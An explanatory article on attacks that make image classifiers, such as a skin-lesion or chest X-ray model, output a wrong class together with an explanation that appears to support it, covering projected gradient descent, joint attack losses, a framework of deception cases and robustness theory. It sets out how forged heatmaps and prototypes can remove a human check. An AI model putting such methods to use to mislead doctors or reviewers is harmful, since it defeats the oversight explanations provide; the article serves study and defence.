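# Explanation-consistent misclassification: attacks that make a model give a wrong answer and a matching reason

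## Adversarial examples, explanations and the attack that joins them

In an explanation-consistent misclassification, an attacker makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output with an explanation that supports it. The idea combines research on adversarial examples with research on explanations. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model misclassifies them while a person still sees the original class. Explanations are the heatmaps, comparisons and written reasons that many systems show beside a prediction so that a doctor, loan officer or security analyst can judge whether to accept it.

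Suppose a clinic uses an image classifier to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. One patient has a malignant lesion with a ragged border and uneven colour towards the edge, but a smooth, evenly brown middle. The classifier labels the original photograph "malignant", and an attacker wants to change that output to "benign".

### Changing the answer

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, give two conditions for an ordinary adversarial example. People must not notice the change, so the input's true class stays the same, and the model's predicted class must change. The altered photograph meets both conditions if a dermatologist still sees the same malignant lesion and the classifier outputs "benign". Most illustrations use images, but Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and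 defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that attackers can do the same to text with misspellings, punctuation errors and swapped words.

A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The two differ only when the classifier has more than two classes, such as a dozen possible diagnoses. The difference matters more when the attacker also wants the explanation to match the wrong answer, because the attacker then has to know which class the explanation should support.

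Researchers translate "unnoticed" into a numerical limit called a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any part of the input. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, a pixel of brightness 0.50 can end up anywhere between 0.47 and 0.53, and every other pixel can also change by up to 0.03. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a limit of this kind and left fuller measures of what looks similar to a person for future research. The budget only approximates what people notice. An attack with a generous ε can stay within its limit and still leave visible speckle, so researchers have to test the altered images on people to find out whether they notice the change.

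The standard way of spending the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from the original photograph and computes, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would bring the model's output closer to the target class. All the pixels then move one small step in the helpful direction. If a pixel has strayed beyond the budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted value, and the procedure starts again from the new image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, write the targeted version as

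$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_{\varepsilon}(x_{\circ})}\left(x^{(i)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell\left(f(x^{(i)}), c_t\right)\right)\right)$$

Here $x_\circ$ is the original photograph, $x^{(i)}$ the version after $i$ steps, $f$ the classifier and $c_t$ the target class, "benign". The loss $\ell$ is large when the output is far from the target. Its gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel, and sgn keeps only the plus or minus sign. The attacker moves each pixel in the opposite direction by a step of size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel that has left the permitted range $\mathcal{B}_{\varepsilon}(x_\circ)$ to the edge of that range. With a step of 0.01, the pixel in the example can go from 0.50 to 0.47 in three steps, but further steps cannot lower it. In the untargeted version, the attacker replaces $c_t$ with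 the true class and increases the loss instead of decreasing it.

Mądry and colleagues investigated whether much stronger attacks might exist within the same budget. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images, using one dataset of small images of handwritten digits and another of everyday objects. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence concerned only the model's answer, and the conjecture does not cover attackers who also want to control the explanation by changing the same pixels.

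PGD needs the model's gradients, so it assumes white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and of any method used to explain it. Under black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box attacks can be considerably less effective. A network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened by training it on adversarial examples classified 46% of everyday-object images correctly under a white-box attack and more than 64% under black-box attacks. Zhang and colleagues assumed white-box access, arguing that an attacker without it can train a substitute model from the target's outputs and attack that. According to *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of the field up to March 2024 by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, most published attacks on explanations also assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method. In a clinic, an engineer at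 the vendor is more likely to have this knowledge than a patient.

### What a system can show beside its answer

An explainer is the method or model component that produces the explanation. Many explainers are post-hoc, meaning that developers apply them to an existing model. A self-explaining model instead produces its reasons as part of making the prediction.

Researchers have studied attribution maps more than any other kind of explanation. An attribution map scores each part of the input by its importance to the prediction, and usually appears as a heatmap over the picture. Some explainers compute the scores from the gradient, on the assumption that a pixel matters if a small change in it would change the output a lot. Others blur or mask parts of the picture and record how the prediction changes. For the unaltered picture of the lesion, a sensible map would highlight the ragged border.

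Other explanations compare the input with prototypes, which are typical members of the predicted class, by showing, for instance, that the lesion resembles confirmed melanomas. A concept explanation relates the prediction to a property that people have a word for. Baniecki and Biecek use the concept of stripes for "zebra", and uneven colour could play the same role for "malignant". Rule explanations take an if-then form. Counterfactual explanations state what would have to be different for the output to change. For example, a bank's system would have granted a loan if the applicant's income had been higher, and the output for the lesion would have been "benign" if its border had been smooth. A model may also produce a written reason, such as "malignant, because the border is irregular and there are several colours".

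These kinds of explanation differ very much in how strongly they support a particular class. A written reason names a property that usually supports one class over another, while an attribution map only marks a location. Vadillo and colleagues repeat the common criticism that such maps identify the relevant parts of an input without showing how the model processes them, and they observe that an attacker could exploit this. For example, a heatmap over the border of the lesion could accompany "malignant" (because the border is ragged) or "benign" (because the border shows nothing wrong).

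### Faithful and plausible

Explanations can be judged on faithfulness and plausibility, which have little to do with each other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process and plausible if it convinces people. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) describes an image classifier that researchers found was recognising horses by the watermark of a photographer who specialised in them. A faithful heatmap for that classifier highlights the watermark, which looks absurd as a reason for "horse". A heatmap highlighting the horse's head and legs would be plausible but would misrepresent how the model works.

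The horse classifier had only learned a shortcut, but the second heatmap would still mislead its reader. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that an unfaithful but plausible explanation may lead users to believe that a model follows a rationale when it does not. Researchers can test plausibility by asking people, but they have only indirect tests for faithfulness. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Written explanations need particular caution. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current work on large language models puts too much weight on whether a model's explanation of its own answer sounds right and too little on whether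 it is faithful.

Plausibility, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it, does not require a correct answer either. An explanation is plausible if it convincingly supports the model's prediction, right or wrong.

### Four outputs for one lesion

The table below shows what the dermatologist might see in four situations. The lesion is malignant in all of them, and in the last three an attacker has altered the photograph.

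| Output | Class shown | Reason shown | What the dermatologist can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right reason | Malignant | The border is ragged and the colour uneven | Answer and reason both agree with the photograph |
| Wrong answer alone | Benign | None | The answer conflicts with her own reading, if she has formed one |
| Wrong answer, odd reason | Benign | A heatmap lights up bare skin in a corner of the picture | The reason has nothing to do with the lesion |
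| Wrong answer, fitting reason | Benign | The lesion is smooth and evenly brown in the middle | The reason points to something real that speaks for "benign" |

The fourth output is an explanation-consistent misclassification. Of the cases they distinguish, Vadillo and colleagues consider this the most direct extension of the adversarial example to models that output explanations. They add that an explanation that fits the wrong class can increase a person's confidence in the prediction. That is a reasonable expectation, but their paper is a conceptual framework and they did not measure anyone's confidence.

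The definition requires an attacker, so it excludes an ordinary error with a persuasive reason, although the dermatologist may be unable to tell such an error from an attack. It also requires a wrong class, so it excludes attacks that change only the explanation, though these can be dangerous too. Pachl and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a CT scan so that the system highlights a different region but gives the same diagnosis, which could mislead a radiologist about where to take a biopsy.

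The definition also leaves open whether the explanation is faithful. The explainer may highlight something the model never used, or the attacker's changes may have made the smooth middle of the lesion decisive, in which case the explanation is accurate even though the answer is wrong. An explanation that fits the class may also fail to convince people. A dermatologist who looks at the lesion's ragged border will not be persuaded by its smooth middle. Whether people believe an explanation must be tested with people, separately from whether it fits the class.

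### Why a matching reason removes a check

Researchers had hoped that explanation methods could uncover adversarial examples and backdoors, according to *SoK* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024), a systematisation of research on attacks against explanations. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small coloured square. An explanation highlights whatever influenced the output most, so it should highlight anything an attacker added to control the output. For a backdoored lesion classifier, the heatmap would highlight the coloured square. Noppel cites several defences that search for triggers in this way.

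Attribution maps also seemed to reveal adversarial examples without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues show ordinary adversarial inputs whose maps differ markedly from those of the same images before the attack, and they call such inputs easily detectable for that reason. But their comparison uses the unaltered image. The dermatologist has only one photograph and one heatmap, and can catch the attack only if the heatmap looks wrong by itself, as it does in the third row of the table.

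In the fourth row that chance is gone. She can still disagree with the answer from her own reading, as she could if there were no explanation, but the reason no longer gives her a separate cause for suspicion. Noppel goes further and argues that explanations attackers can forge may leave a system more vulnerable than it would be without any, because operators may accept "good-looking" ones without scrutiny. This is true only if people look less closely when a reason fits, and forging a heatmap in a laboratory does not test how people behave.

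### A reason that fits and a reason that stays the same

An attacker can keep an explanation from looking suspicious in two ways. One is to produce a class-consistent explanation, which fits the class the model outputs, whether or not that class is correct. The other is a preserved explanation, which stays close to the explanation for the unaltered input even though the prediction has changed. A joint attack sets goals for the prediction and the explanation at the same time, and can aim for either kind of explanation.

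In the lesion example, a preserved reason can fail to support the wrong answer. The original output was "malignant", with a ragged border and uneven colour as the reason. If the attacker flips the class and preserves the reason, a system that writes its reasons now displays "benign, because the border is ragged and the colour uneven". A dermatologist would see the contradiction. If the system shows a heatmap instead, the preserved version still highlights the border. She may find nothing odd in it, because a location alone conveys so little about the reason, yet it may give her no reason to believe "benign". Noppel and Wressnegger make a related point about how stable explanations should be. When the predicted class changes, the explanation answers a different question, such as why the image shows a cat instead of why it shows a dog, so it should be allowed to change. By that reasoning, a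 preserved heatmap explains the original "malignant" output rather than the new one.

The usual classifications of attacks do not capture this difference. Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks into those that change only the prediction (explanation-preserving), only the explanation (prediction-preserving), or both (dual). Baniecki and Biecek list ten common attacks in a similar notation, and only two involve a changed prediction. In "full disguise" the explanation stays similar, and in "red-herring" it becomes different. A heatmap over the smooth middle of the lesion, which supports "benign", and a heatmap over bare skin, which supports nothing, would both count as red herrings.

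Preservation is much easier to score than class consistency, which may be why so many experiments test it. The experimenter computes the distance between the heatmaps from before and after the attack, without having to interpret either. Zhang and colleagues introduce their joint attack, ADV², with an example of preservation, although their method accepts any target map the attacker chooses. To test for class consistency, an experimenter has to know what a reason for the wrong class looks like. One option is to use as the target a heatmap that the explainer produced for a genuine member of that class, here a lesion that really is benign. Noppel and Wressnegger recommend taking the target from a real reference image because this ensures that the forged explanation is plausible, though a heatmap that suits one photograph may highlight the wrong part of another. The more direct test is to hide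 the predicted class, show people the image and the explanation, and ask which class the explanation supports.

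## Conceptual analysis: which wrong answers and explanations could deceive a person

An attacker who can choose both the answer and the explanation needs a pair that a person will accept. In 2021 Vadillo and colleagues worked out which pairs might succeed, depending on what the person knows and why she is reading the explanation. They later extended this framework in *Adversarial Attacks in Explainable Machine Learning* (2025), which illustrates it with attacks on a chest X-ray and everyday photographs.

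### The model, the person and the true class

For an input $x$, such as the photograph of the malignant lesion, $f(x)$ is the class the model predicts, $h(x)$ is the class a person would assign, and $y$ is the true class. In the same framework, $A_f(x)$ is the model's explanation and $A_h(x)$ is the explanation the person would give for her judgement. While the system is in use, neither the model nor the person has access to $y$.

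In the framework, $A_f(x) \approx A_h(x)$ means that the model's explanation agrees with the person's, and $A_f(x) \sim f(x)$ means that it is class-consistent, giving reasons typical of the predicted class. A smooth, evenly brown middle is a typical reason for "benign", so an explanation that cites it for that class is class-consistent even if the dermatologist would never cite it for this lesion. Neither relation has a formula, so someone has to judge each case. Vadillo and colleagues acknowledge that two explanations rarely agree completely and that partial agreement is hard to define.

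Without explanations, there are four combinations of model and human judgement:

- The model and the person are both right, $f(x) = h(x) = y$.
- Only the model is wrong, $f(x) \neq h(x) = y$.
- Only the person is wrong, $h(x) \neq f(x) = y$.
- Both are wrong, and they may have chosen the same wrong class or different ones.

An ordinary adversarial example alters an input that both the model and a person classify correctly, so that only the model gets it wrong. A person who sees the output will notice that it conflicts with her own judgement, so the attack does harm only if she cannot correct the error in time. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of an altered traffic sign, which causes a serious accident only if the driver of the self-driving car does not take over quickly enough.

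### Confirming a mistake the person has already made

Suppose instead that the dermatologist misreads the malignant lesion as benign, while the classifier outputs "malignant". The disagreement gives her a reason to look again. If an attacker changes the output to "benign", she loses that reason, because the classifier's output now matches her mistake. Vadillo and colleagues call this a human error confirmation attack and write its goal as $f(x) = h(x) \neq y$. They have in mind difficult tasks such as medical imaging, where even experts sometimes make mistakes.

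This attack works even when the model gives no explanation. With only two classes, the attacker doesn't need to know the person's mistake in advance, because only one mistake is possible. An attacker who changes the model's answer from "malignant" to "benign" on many photographs will confirm the dermatologist's error whenever she has made one, although she may notice the attack on the photographs she reads correctly. With a dozen possible diagnoses, the attacker would have to guess which wrong one she had in mind.

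### Cases with an explanation

For the cases with explanations, the framework normally assumes that the person classifies the input correctly and for good reasons, and that the model did so before the attack. The table applies the main cases to the malignant lesion.

| Case | Answer | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 | Right | Differs from the person's, $A_f(x) \not\approx A_h(x)$ | "Malignant, because the lesion is very large", although it is small |
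| A.2.1 | Wrong | Differs from the person's but fits the wrong answer, $A_f(x) \sim f(x)$ | "Benign, because the middle is smooth and evenly brown" |
| A.2.2 | Wrong | Differs from the person's and fits neither the answer nor the true class | "Mole, because the surface is rough like a wart's" |
| A.3 | Wrong | Agrees with the person's and fits the true class, $A_f(x) \sim y$ | "Benign, because the border is ragged" |

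In case A.1, the model's answer is correct, but the attack can still do harm. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's model correctly rejects a loan application but gives the applicant's age as the reason, when the real problem is a low salary, so the applicant does not know what to correct. Vadillo and colleagues list this as a separate subcase, A.1.1, because age would be a coherent reason for rejecting a loan but is the wrong reason for this applicant. The same technique can hide discrimination behind a neutral reason.

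Case A.2.1 is explanation-consistent misclassification. Vadillo and colleagues write that the model is "not only fooled but also supports its own misclassification". The dermatologist now faces both the wrong label, "benign", and an argument for it.

In A.2.2, the model's answer, the class its explanation supports and the true class are all different. Vadillo and colleagues expect people to notice this mismatch, but list it as useful to an attacker who wants people to stop trusting the model. A.2.2 requires at least three classes, because with two, an explanation that contradicts a wrong answer can only support the true class. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a manipulated skin-lesion classifier whose explanations contradict its prediction.

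The 2021 version inferred that the explanation in A.2.2 could not fit the true class because the person disagreed with it. This does not follow, since in A.1.1 the person disagrees with a reason that does fit the true class. The published version therefore states the mismatch as a separate condition. As a result, neither subcase of A.2 covers a wrong answer with a reason that fits the true class but differs from the person's own.

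In A.3, the person accepts the reason, but it supports a different answer. An attacker can get around this by finding an ambiguous explanation, one that fits both the true class and the wrong class. A heatmap over the lesion's border is ambiguous, but the sentence "benign, because the border is ragged" is not. An ambiguous A.3 explanation supports the wrong output, so this version also counts as an explanation-consistent misclassification. Unlike in A.2.1, the person already agrees with the reason.

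How an attacker can achieve this depends on the type of explanation. A heatmap has to mark visible parts of the picture that mean something to people and matter for the decision. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class can mark a region that supports that class, while one who would accept any wrong class can spread the heat evenly. A prototype has to show features that are visible in the input and typical of the output class. Vadillo and colleagues expect general prototypes, such as parts of objects, to be easier to exploit than complete examples. They knew of no attack on prototype explanations that was designed to take the user's judgement into account.

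### Who reads the explanation

The framework also distinguishes eight scenarios, S1 to S8, which can overlap. The table uses the published version's numbering; the 2021 version swaps S6 and S7.

| Scenario | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| S1: Nobody can correct the output in time | Self-driving cars, filtering of online content | Only a wrong answer |
| S2: Developers test or debug the model | Finding out why a self-driving car made an error | A reason that justifies the error or hides a fault |
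| S3: The model's decision outranks the expert's | Predicting reoffending, credit risk | The same as in S2 |
| S4: The user has no expertise | Bank customers who do not know the lending criteria | Any change to the answer, the explanation or both |
| S5: The user has medium expertise | Difficult medical diagnoses, economic forecasts | A reason that fits the visible features, the output class or both |
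| S6: The user is expert in some respects | Someone who can recognise a dog but not its breed | An answer and a reason that fit what the user knows |
| S7: The user is highly expert | Pictures with several objects, ambiguous sentences | An ambiguous explanation |
| S8: The explanation matters more than the answer | Predicting machine failures, choosing a treatment | A wrong explanation, with or without a wrong answer |

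Explanations make no practical difference in S1 because the car has to brake before anyone could read one. An attacker therefore needs only an ordinary adversarial example. In S2, an engineer examines the same car's explanations after an error, and one that makes the error look justified could lead her to leave the fault in place.

Novices are the easiest to deceive because they have little to compare the output with. A bank customer who does not know how the bank assesses applications has no reliable $h(x)$ or $A_h(x)$ of her own, so even a poor reason may not look suspicious. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that systems for such users need the strongest protection. Someone with medium expertise can reject more explanations. She may be unable to diagnose a skin lesion but can see where its dark spots are, so a heatmap that highlights bare skin would probably not deceive her, but one that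 highlights the dark spots might.

The 2021 version calls ambiguity "the only way" to make experts believe a wrong prediction, whereas the published version says only that ambiguity can do so. The reason given in both versions is that a highly expert user will "by definition" notice a wrong output or explanation. This conclusion follows from how the paper defines expertise, so it is not evidence of how often specialists notice such errors. It is also hard to reconcile with human error confirmation, which relies on an expert who has made a mistake. The framework lists complex medical diagnosis under medium expertise, so an experienced dermatologist may belong in S7 for most lesions and in S5 for a difficult one.

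### Demonstrations on X-rays and photographs

The published version illustrates these attacks on two image classifiers. One sorts chest X-rays into Covid-19, other pneumonia and normal, with 92.6% accuracy. The other sorts photographs into 1,000 classes of animals and everyday objects, with 74.9% accuracy.

Vadillo and colleagues made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses the activation maps from the network's last convolutional layer. Each map shows where in the picture the network has detected a certain pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by how much it raises the score of the predicted class, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. For the photographs, the researchers also used a prototype explanation, which shows the three training images of the predicted class that are closest to the input in the network's internal representation.

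They used projected gradient descent for the attacks, with a loss that combines the two goals:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{pred}}(x, y_t) + \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{expl}}(x, m_t)$$

The term $L_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is the usual loss for the target class $y_t$, and $L_{\mathrm{expl}}$ measures how far the explanation is from the target explanation $m_t$. For a heatmap, $L_{\mathrm{expl}}$ is the distance between the current map and the target map. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the attacker ignores the explanation, which gives an ordinary adversarial example, and at 1 the attacker ignores the answer.

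The X-ray in the demonstration shows a patient with Covid-19, and the classifier initially labels it correctly. An ordinary attack changed the output to "normal" and happened to move the heatmap to the centre and right edge of the picture, mostly onto irrelevant areas. Vadillo and colleagues point out that an ordinary attack does not always disturb the heatmap in this way. They then produced the same wrong answer with three heatmaps of their choice:

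- The original map, as an example of A.3.
- A roughly even map over both lungs, as an example of A.2.1.
- A map over everything except the lungs, as an example of A.2.2.

Another attack kept the correct answer "Covid-19" but removed the left half of the heatmap, which could mislead a doctor about where the disease is (A.1.1).

The even map over the lungs supports "normal" because a reader can take it to mean that the model checked both lungs and found nothing. The paper notes that the same map would be a poor reason for diagnosing a disease, since it would not show where the disease was. "Normal" is a convenient target because, to support a false "pneumonia", the attacker would have to mark something that looks like pneumonia, and the X-ray may contain nothing like that. But the map supports "normal" only weakly. The paper describes it as non-informative but consistent, and a reader who saw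 only the X-ray and the map would have little reason to guess "normal".

The example for A.2.2 does not quite match its definition, which requires an explanation that fits some third class. A heatmap over the area outside the lungs supports no diagnosis.

One of the photographs shows a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog. The attacks changed the output to "Kuvasz" (another large white breed), "white wolf" and "Labrador retriever", and kept the original heatmap each time. The highlighted features are ambiguous and fit all these animals to some extent, so the preserved explanation is also class-consistent. The lesion example is different because a ragged border is evidence against "benign". Whether preserving an explanation is enough for the attacker therefore depends on how similar the two classes look.

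A second photograph shows a curly-coated retriever and a suit. The dataset labels it as the dog, but the attack made the model answer "suit" with a heatmap over the suit. Vadillo and colleagues present this as an example of A.2.1 that could work on people with high expertise. An expert might well accept the answer because the picture contains a suit. But she would not believe anything false about the photograph, and the answer counts as wrong mainly because the dataset allows only one label. The harm would be greater if an X-ray showed two diseases and the attacker directed attention to the less serious one.

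In an attack on explanations that use prototypes, the model's answer changed from "Labrador retriever" to "Doberman". The attackers chose three training images from the Doberman class that shared features with the original dog, and at least one contained a similar-looking dog. They then altered the input so that these images became its nearest prototypes. The Doberman images nearest to the unaltered photograph were much less convincing. A person comparing the pictures would see a real resemblance, but it would be partly to an animal that is not a Doberman.

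Vadillo and colleagues selected these examples and did not set out to measure how often the attacks succeed. They state that they have no expertise in reading chest X-rays and that they assumed the original heatmap was reasonable because the dataset includes no correct ones. They thank two doctors for assessing the X-ray attacks and validating the claims about them. The doctors' review makes it more credible that the pictures illustrate the cases correctly, but it does not test whether a doctor unaware of the attack would accept the false "normal".

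### When the person already sees the true class

In A.2.1, the framework assumes that the person has classified the input correctly and would give different reasons from the model's. The dermatologist thinks the photograph shows a malignant lesion because of the border, then reads "benign, because the middle is smooth and even". It is not obvious why this should persuade her, and the framework only assumes that it can.

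The notation cannot express persuasion either, because $h(x)$ depends only on the photograph and not on what the system shows beside it. One could add the person's judgement before she sees the output, $h_0$, and her judgement afterwards, $h_1$. The explanation-consistent attack then persuades her if $h_0 = y$ and $h_1 = f(x) \neq y$. In human error confirmation she was already wrong, so $h_0 = h_1 = f(x) \neq y$. A novice may have no $h_0$ and adopt the model's answer.

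A matching reason probably matters most when the person is undecided. If the dermatologist is hesitating between "benign" and "malignant", the smooth middle of the lesion is a true observation that supports "benign". If she is certain, the reason may have no effect. It could even work against the attacker, because a specific reason, unlike a bare "benign", gives her something to check, and she can hardly check the middle of the lesion without seeing the border around it.

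The wrong answer may also be persuasive mostly on its own, since people who trust the system might accept "benign" with or without a reason. To measure the reason's effect, an experimenter would have to show the same wrong answer with a matching reason, a poor reason and no reason, and compare how many people accept it in each case.

### Ruling out the cases

Some guarantees against these attacks would cover more cases than others. Noppel arranges notions of robustness for explained predictions in a hierarchy and examines which of them imply others. His three types of attack correspond roughly to the cases above: prediction-preserving attacks to A.1, dual attacks to A.2, and explanation-preserving attacks to A.3.

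Such guarantees would exclude different cases. A proof that no change within the budget $\varepsilon$ alters a correct prediction would exclude A.2 and A.3, since both need a wrong answer, and would also exclude human error confirmation. Only A.1 would remain. A proof that the explanation always stays close to a good original would exclude A.1 and A.2 but not A.3. This might be insufficient, because the white dog's unchanged heatmap also suited the wrong classes. A proof that the prediction and the explanation never change together would exclude only A.2.

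The cases match Noppel's types only roughly because his types describe changes in the system's output, while the cases also depend on what a person thinks. For instance, his dual attacks include both A.2.1 and A.2.2.

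## Theory: why one small change can alter both the answer and the explanation

An attacker who wants a wrong answer and a matching reason has to produce both by changing the same pixels. An ordinary misclassification already produces some reasons for the wrong class, because many explainers score the evidence for whichever class the model predicts. When an attack changes the output for a lesion from "malignant" to "benign", the heatmap from such an explainer shows the evidence for "benign". The attacker still has to make that evidence plausible to a person.

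The formula for class activation mapping (CAM), a close relative of Grad-CAM, shows why. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the map for class $c$ is

$$m_c[i,j] = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k[i,j], \qquad \sum_{i,j} m_c[i,j] \approx z_c$$

As in Grad-CAM, $a_k[i,j]$ is the value of activation map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $w_{k,c}$ is that map's weight for class $c$. The sum of class $c$'s map over the whole picture approximates the class's score $z_c$, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. For the model to predict "benign", the map for "benign" must have a larger total than the map of any other class. An ordinary attack doesn't control where in the picture this total comes from, so it may come from bare skin. A joint attack also controls the location, and can put the evidence on the smooth middle of the lesion.

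### A linear classifier

A constructed example with three features shows how much more the input must change to gain the extra control. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights here are (3, −1, −2). A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) scores 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.5, so the classifier outputs A.

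The explainer outputs each product as that feature's contribution. This method is called gradient × input. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) notes that it gives exact contributions when the model is linear. The explanation is therefore faithful in every row of the table below.

| Input | Score | Class | Feature 1, for A | Feature 2, for B | Feature 3, for B |
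|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | A | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Attack on the answer, ε = 0.1: (0.4, 0.5, 0.4) | −0.1 | B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Joint attack, ε = 0.2: (0.3, 0.6, 0.2) | −0.1 | B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the original input, features 2 and 3 already favor B, but feature 1 outweighs them. An attack on the answer alone strengthens both features' support for B, and feature 3 contributes the most. Suppose a person would find feature 3 absurd as the main reason for B but feature 2 sensible. The attacker then needs feature 2 to contribute the most, as it does in the last row.

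To change only the answer, the attacker lowers feature 1 and raises features 2 and 3, each by ε. The score falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − (3 + 1 + 2)ε = 0.5 − 6ε, which is negative when ε exceeds about 0.083.

For the joint attack, lowering feature 1 and raising feature 2 still help. Feature 3 is where the two goals conflict, because raising it pushes the score towards B but also strengthens the reason that the attacker wants in second place. If $d$ is the change in feature 3, the attacker needs

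$$0.5 - 4\varepsilon - 2d < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4 + \varepsilon > 2(0.3 + d)$$

The left-hand condition makes the answer B and requires $2d > 0.5 - 4\varepsilon$. The right-hand condition puts feature 2 ahead of feature 3 and requires $2d < \varepsilon - 0.2$. A suitable $d$ exists only if $0.5 - 4\varepsilon < \varepsilon - 0.2$, so ε must exceed 0.14. At exactly 0.14, the input (0.36, 0.54, 0.27) has a score of zero and the two reasons tie at 0.54.

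In this example, changing the answer and also choosing the leading reason takes a perturbation about two-thirds larger than changing the answer alone. The ratio depends on the numbers. With a different input, the joint attack could need no extra perturbation, or could be impossible within any reasonable limit.

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) proves that, for one-layer networks (which include linear classifiers) and under certain conditions, training a model's attributions to resist small input changes is equivalent to training its predictions to resist them. In the example, a budget of ε can move the score by at most 6ε and the three contributions by at most 6ε in total. One safeguard therefore limits changes to both the prediction and its attributions, although an attacker with enough budget can still alter them.

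### The same attack under other explainers

The joint attack in the table relies on how the system displays contributions. Feature 1 still contributes 0.9 to class A, more than either feature contributes to B. A display that keeps only the evidence for the predicted class, as Grad-CAM does, would hide feature 1's contribution. If the display ranked features by the size of their contribution, regardless of direction, feature 1 would rank first until the attacker's budget exceeded 0.275, where 0.4 + ε overtakes 3(0.5 − ε).

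For a linear model, by contrast, a plain gradient map is the same for every input, because the gradient consists of the model's weights (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*). No perturbation, however large, would bring feature 2 to the top of this map. But an attacker who only wants to preserve the explanation needs no extra effort, since the map still highlights feature 1, the strongest evidence for A, after the answer changes to B.

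### Curved decision surfaces

In a deep network, the gradient can change from one input to the next. Ghorbani and colleagues describe this with the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives, which records how the gradient changes as the input moves. For a small change $\delta$ to the input and a class score $S$,

$$\nabla_x S(x+\delta) - \nabla_x S(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so changing the input does not change its gradient. The simplest model considered vulnerable applies one non-linear function to a weighted sum, $S = g(w^\top x)$. In this model, the input direction that changes the explanation fastest also changes the prediction fastest. All importance scores grow or shrink by the same factor, though, so a heatmap that shows only relative importance would look the same after the attack. An attack can change the pattern only if the network combines several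 weighted sums.

Suppose that a small network outputs the larger of two features, and that the class is A if the output is above 0.505 and B if it is below. A network can compute this exactly with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero: $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$. For the input (0.51, 0.50), only feature 1 affects the output, so a gradient map gives it all the importance. An attacker with ε = 0.01 has three options:

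- (0.50, 0.51) keeps the answer A but moves all the importance to feature 2.
- (0.504, 0.50) changes the answer to B and preserves the explanation.
- (0.50, 0.504) changes the answer to B and moves all the importance to feature 2.

The attacker can do this because the input lies near a corner. Inputs with the same output form an L-shaped line, and the gradient, which is always perpendicular to that line, turns by a right angle at the corner. Deep networks with ReLUs have many such corners in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues say that high dimension adds to the problem because tiny changes to many pixels add up. They also show that in a two-layer network, the direction that most damages the prediction differs from the one that most damages the explanation, and they report that the two can be at right angles. An attacker can then change either the prediction or the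 explanation with less effect on the other.

Dombrowski and colleagues turn this picture into a bound. They replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus, whose parameter $\beta$ controls how sharp the corner is, and prove that

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby inputs with the same output, and $h$ is the gradient map scaled to length 1. $d_g$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface of inputs that share this output, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of that surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface, so it can turn only as fast as the surface bends. In their proof, Dombrowski and colleagues limit the bending by bounding the second derivatives, then multiply by the length of the path.

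In the two-feature example, softplus with $\beta$ = 1,000 leaves the corner almost as sharp, and moving from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51) still shifts nearly all the importance from feature 1 to feature 2. With $\beta$ = 1, the same move lowers feature 1's share only from 50.25% to 49.75%, which is why smoothing is a natural defence. But two inputs can be much farther apart along a winding surface than in a straight line, so photographs that look identical may have very different explanations even where the surface bends gently.

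The bound is only an upper limit, so a large value does not prove that an attack exists. For an ordinary ReLU network, $\beta$ is effectively infinite and the bound sets no limit. The bound also compares only inputs with the same output, so it does not cover joint attacks, which change the output.

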